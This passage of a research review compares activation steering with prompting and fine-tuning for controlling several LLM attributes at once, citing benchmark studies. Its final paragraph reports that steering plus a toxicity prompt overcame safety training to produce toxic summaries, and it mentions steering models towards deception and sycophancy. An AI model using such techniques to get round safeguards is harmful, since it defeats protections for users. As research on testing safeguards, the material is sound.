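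One merging result suggests that helpfulness suffers from mixing vectors as well as from the length of the combined vector. Sun and colleagues could apply a single personality vector at a strength of 2.0 without lowering AlpacaEval scores, but with five vectors the scores dropped once the strengths added up to more than 2.0. If the vectors are about equally long, five at 0.4 each can't be longer together than one at 2.0, and they are shorter unless all of them point the same way.

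### Which attributes combine cheaply

Combinations have so far lost the least control and quality when the attributes can easily coexist in the same text. For example, an answer can be in German and also comply with a request. In the study by Kang and colleagues, combining language and compliance gave steadier results across languages than combining both with concision. Formatting rules that a program can check also combined well.

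In Kang and colleagues' tests, both attributes appeared and the answers stayed relevant, but they did not measure performance on MMLU or maths. They also cut answers off after 64 tokens unless concision was one of the attributes, so damage that builds up over a long answer would not have shown.

The health service would want a model that is warm without being sycophantic, but reducing sycophancy can also reduce warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how often a model preferred the warm answer to a two-choice question. It did so 61.5% of the time without steering and 66.0% with the warmth vector. When they steered sycophancy down instead, warmth fell to 26.5%, and adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30.0%. Their method for separating the two directions raised it to 43.0%, still far below the unsteered level. Sycophancy fell from 85.0% to 51.5% in both settings that combined the two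 controls.

The training examples may partly explain this. Ogasawara and colleagues found that hardly any of their examples were warm without also being sycophantic, even though they had designed each set to show only one trait. A vector made from such examples will carry some of both traits. Better examples might reduce the capability lost when combining this pair, and an engineer can check for the problem before steering by scoring each set of examples for the other trait.

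### A test that separates number from strength

Existing studies tend to vary either the number of controls or their strength while holding the other fixed, or to change both together. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) raised the strength of a single control for "evil" and found that MMLU accuracy fell. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the change in MMLU over a range of relative strengths, also with one control at a time. Ogasawara and colleagues varied the strengths of two controls independently, with 17 values for one trait and nine for the other, but scored only the traits. None of these studies measures general ability while varying the number of controls and their strength independently.

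Such a test could start with about ten attributes that each respond to steering alone. The experimenter would draw several random groups of each size from one to four, as Jiang and colleagues did, so that hard-to-steer attributes are equally common at every size. They would then steer with each group at several total relative strengths η, split among the attributes in proportion to what each needs alone. A judge should score one attribute per call, because scores in ORBIT's tests rose with the number of tones the judge rated at once.

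The grid would allow two comparisons at equal length. If the four vectors are at right angles and only the length of their sum matters, four attributes at full strength should reduce capability as much as one at double strength. Any further loss is interference. Replacing three of the four vectors with random directions of the same length would show whether that loss comes from the attributes themselves or from adding any four vectors.

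Measuring ability would require at least one multiple-choice test and one with long written answers, each with far more than 100 questions. With 1,300 questions, the confidence interval around a score of 85% narrows to about plus or minus 2 points. Testing four group sizes, with five groups of controls per size and four strengths, would take 80 runs of every benchmark per model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* left three models of 30 to 70 billion parameters out of its MMLU tests because they required too much compute, even with a single control.

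## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The health service could also write "Be cautious, concise and warm, and use plain words" at the top of every conversation, without editing the model's activations or weights. That takes a minute, requires no training examples, and works with commercial models whose weights only their developers can access. The model then has to read a few dozen extra tokens in each conversation. Steering and fine-tuning are worth the extra work only if they control the attributes better than this prompt does, or damage the answers less.

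### One concept at a time

Yang and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their test suite, SteerScope, builds on AxBench, which covers 500 steering targets but measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following. Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one scores how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, and eleven measure side effects: relevance to the question, fluency, MMLU, language understanding, maths, IFEval, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. The other three measure whether the effect persists in other languages, and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

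Yang and colleagues ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths. They combined the side effects by dividing the loss on each of eleven metrics by that metric's range and averaging the results, so a score of 0.1 means an average loss of a tenth of the range. Their baseline was a prompt that a larger language model wrote for each concept. In both Gemma models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt without greater combined side effects.

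One of the strongest methods was A-PSR, which trains a steering direction and a gate at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt. At its best overall strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The table comes from a smaller test, on 50 concepts and English questions. It gives the gain in concept expression and the loss of relevance compared with the unsteered model, both on a scale from 0 to 2. (Full fine-tuning covered only 13 concepts in the 2B model and 15 in the 9B.)

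| Method | 2B, concept gain | 2B, relevance loss | 9B, concept gain | 9B, relevance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 1.084 | 0.038 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 1.453 | 0.514 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 1.410 | 0.198 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.819 | 0.187 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.860 | 0.527 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.457 | 0.379 |

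In the 2B model, A-PSR produced 37% more of the concept than the written prompt but lost more than four times as much relevance. A-PSR still gained more on AxBench's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency (0.95, against 0.84 for the prompt), and it also led in the 9B model. An operator who badly wants the concept to show might accept the side effects.

The wording of the prompt also affects the comparison, since steering can do better than a crude prompt but worse than a careful one. The fixed prompt is an instruction to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. In the 9B model, it produced slightly more of the concept than A-PSR did but reduced relevance by more than twice as much.

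Fine-tuning did no better than the written prompt. In the 9B model, answers from both LoRA and full fine-tuning expressed the concept less and were less relevant than the prompted answers. Both methods used only 72 example answers per concept, though, and might improve with more.

The difference of means, which is close to CAA, did worst in the table. The choice of layer may have hurt its results. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20. That is about halfway through the 9B model but three quarters of the way through the 2B model, which is later than the layers where Raj found that CAA works best.

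A-PSR's lead on the combined score also depends on having enough examples. With 24 labelled answers per concept instead of 144, the written prompt scored highest in both models. When the 2B model was given questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the prompt kept its full effect, A-PSR kept 92% of its combined gain, and the difference of means kept 46%. A health service whose patients write in several languages would have to retest its vectors in each language.

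SteerScope is a limited guide for that service because it tests one concept at a time, in two fairly small models. Its concepts came from sparse autoencoder features, and its prompt-writing method requires the concept to appear even where it seems out of place, so the task itself causes some loss of relevance. Caution about ibuprofen doesn't take an answer off topic in the same way.

Giving the eleven side effects equal weight is another arbitrary choice, since it counts social bias twice and maths once. Yang and colleagues tested whether the weighting mattered by drawing a million random weightings. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws produced no rival that beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. That share was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B when most of the weight fell on a few metrics, so the result would mostly hold for operators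 with different priorities.

### Traits, personas and summaries

Results are more mixed for behaviours closer to the health service's attributes. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared this with prompts such as "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

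| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Adding a "Marie Curie" direction may change the tone of an answer without adding any facts about what she did. Caution and warmth are dispositions, so they should be among the easier targets for steering. Writing for experts requires knowledge as well as tone, so a prompt probably suits it better.

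Steering scored much worse than prompting on coherence (49.3 compared with about 88) and relevance (44.0 compared with around 80). However, these averages cover all trials. If those trials include the highest strengths, where coherence approached zero, the averages include many settings that no operator would choose, and the gap at a sensible strength would be smaller.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) reports results separately for each steering strength. The study used difference-of-means vectors to steer the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Steering controlled sentiment better than prompting in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B scored −0.08 with the neutral prompt, 0.27 with an encouraging prompt, 0.20 with a vector at strength 1, and 0.79 with a vector at strength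 2. In larger models the two methods were about equal, because both improved with size but prompting improved more.

Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Steering damaged it in all the models once the strength went beyond about 2 in either direction. The summaries first included made-up facts that suited the steered attribute, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with that attribute. Made-up facts were more common with sentiment than with reading level, so a medical assistant steered towards warmth could add a recovery that never happened to a summary of a patient's notes.

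Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining a prompt with a moderate vector. In Gemma 12B, the combination moved sentiment to about ±0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. If capability loss grows with the square of the strength, the weaker vector would do about a ninth of the damage. The advantage shrank at higher strengths, where the combination could damage the text more than steering alone did.

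Combining steering with a prompt might help even more with several attributes. Four vectors at right angles, each at a third of full strength, should together cause 4/9 of the loss from one vector at full strength, provided that the prompt makes up for the weaker steering on all four attributes. Braun and colleagues steered only one attribute at a time, so this condition is untested.

### Learned tokens that stand for instructions

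Kang and colleagues' vectors did better than prompting on some combinations of attributes and worse on others. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* presents a larger comparison and a method that lies between a prompt and a vector.

Radevski and colleagues train extra input vectors, called steering tokens, each of which replaces a written instruction in the prompt, such as "Answer in French". The model stays frozen, and training has two stages:

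1. For each behaviour, run the model once on a question with the written instruction and once on the question with the new token instead. Adjust the token until the two runs predict the same answer, as measured by KL divergence.
2. Freeze those tokens and train one more, the combining token, which goes between two behaviour tokens. The aim is the same, but the written version now contains both instructions.

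The second stage also has a penalty that keeps the combining token's vector c at right angles to each behaviour token's vector b:

loss = KL divergence + 0.5 × Σ cos²(c, b)

The penalty is meant to stop the combining token from becoming a copy of some behaviour. In tests on Qwen3 4B, accuracy on unseen two-behaviour combinations was 49.7% without a combining token and 69.1% with one.

Radevski and colleagues used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering languages, word counts, sentence counts, and capitalisation styles. They left four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) out of the combining token's training. A combination is "unseen" in the table if it includes at least one of the four. The token's training included no combinations of three behaviours. Each figure is the percentage of answers from Qwen3 8B that satisfied every behaviour in the combination.

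| Method | Two, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA adapters (DARE) | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens, no combining token | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with combining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

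Prompting with written instructions also scores lower on the unseen combinations, even though it involves no training on either group, so those combinations must be harder. For example, German capitalises all nouns, which conflicts with title case.

CAA failed completely. Its text scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the strength chosen for single behaviours may have been far too high when several vectors were added together. Adding the same vector at every token is also a poor way to make a model stop after 50 words. Merging worked fairly well on pairs of familiar behaviours, but its performance then dropped the most, which fits the interference between adapters that other merging studies report.

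Whether tokens work better than written instructions depends on the model. On unseen combinations of three behaviours, tokens were more accurate in all three Qwen models, but slightly less accurate in Llama 8B (39.5%, compared with 40.2% for instructions), OLMo 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Using tokens and instructions together was more accurate than using instructions alone in every model, and reached 52.9% in Llama 8B. Tokens were also more sensitive to order. Rearranging three tokens in Qwen3 8B changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average, a larger change than rearranging written instructions produced.

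For the health service, a steering token would be easier to add than a jointly trained gate, because the combining token can stay as it is. But a program cannot check for caution or warmth, and Radevski and colleagues leave such attributes to future work.

### How many instructions a prompt can hold

Models also comply less with prompts as instructions accumulate. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of up to 500 keywords. When the list had 500 keywords, even the best model included only 68% of them.

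Newer models have surpassed that result. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) and found that current models included almost all 500 words. With longer lists, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000, while GPT 5.5, despite one dip, still included 99% at 5,000. Some models refused the task or ran out of room instead of skipping words. Arize's test was not peer reviewed, and including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow.

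Mixed rules are much harder. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, required and forbidden words, paragraph counts and exact opening or closing text. By 80 rules, none of the models produced an answer that satisfied every rule, whatever the format of the list. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models at 160 rules, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. (Eliav's paper has not been through peer review either.)

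Arize measured the share of rules a model followed, while Eliav measured the share of answers that followed every rule, so their results conflict less than they appear to. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all the rules in 81% of answers when given four rules, but in fewer than 2% when given 80.

The kind of instruction can matter more than the number, since one hard instruction can fail more often than a few dozen easy ones do on average. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested up to ten text instructions together in *When Instructions Multiply*. In their tests with a single instruction, GPT-4o included a required keyword 98% of the time but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time.

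A current commercial model can easily keep track of four attributes, so the number of instructions is no reason for the health service to prefer steering. Steering seems to handle fewer attributes at once than prompting does. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, most ways of combining four vectors left hardly any of the requested style. Prompting's advantage is probably smaller in the small open models that researchers usually steer, since Qwen3 8B satisfied three written instructions in only 54% of answers when the combination was difficult. Keywords also rarely conflict with one another, so a model that can include 5,000 of them may still struggle to be both thorough and brief.

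### What steering can do that a prompt can't

The clearest advantage of steering is that an operator can set its strength as a number, and can choose that number to fit a limit on capability loss, as Raj did. Braun and colleagues found that sentiment in Llama 8B rose steadily with the strength of the vector. Adverbs such as "slightly" and "very" give a prompt much coarser control. Yang and colleagues ran each prompt at a single strength, so SteerScope doesn't test how much control careful wording could give. Formulas like those of Dekoninck and colleagues can give prompts continuous weights too, but they require extra runs.

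A second argument for steering is that it should hold up better in long conversations. An instruction at the start becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, while a steering vector acts on every new token with the same strength. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of a practical advantage. Eliav also tested whether models could recall facts from a document in contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed high up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply, but recalling facts is a different ability from keeping to a tone.

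Keeping a steering vector active throughout a conversation can also keep degrading the model's responses. Herbster and colleagues found that constant steering made models repeat themselves across turns. The health service could instead repeat its instruction with each message, which would use a few more tokens, and test whether the assistant was still cautious after fifty exchanges.

Steering might also suit attributes that are hard to put into words. A clinic may have a way of talking to anxious patients that its doctors recognise but can't describe, and a steering vector can be made from examples alone. Most of the experiments can't test this, because they start from a written description. Bas and Novak made their vectors with prompts that asked for each behaviour, and A-PSR also learns from written prompts.

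The fairest comparison for steering is a prompt that contains the same examples. Steering outperformed such prompts in tests by Scalena and colleagues. This gives the claim some support, but the tests used attributes such as informality, which are easy to describe in a sentence.

Steering can sometimes produce behaviour that a model resists when prompted. In Bas and Novak's tests, it raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did. This might be useful to a company testing its model's safeguards, but it doesn't always work. In Braun and colleagues' tests, steering alone made summaries incoherent at the strength needed to overcome safety training. When they added a prompt asking for toxicity, moderate steering was enough to produce toxic summaries.
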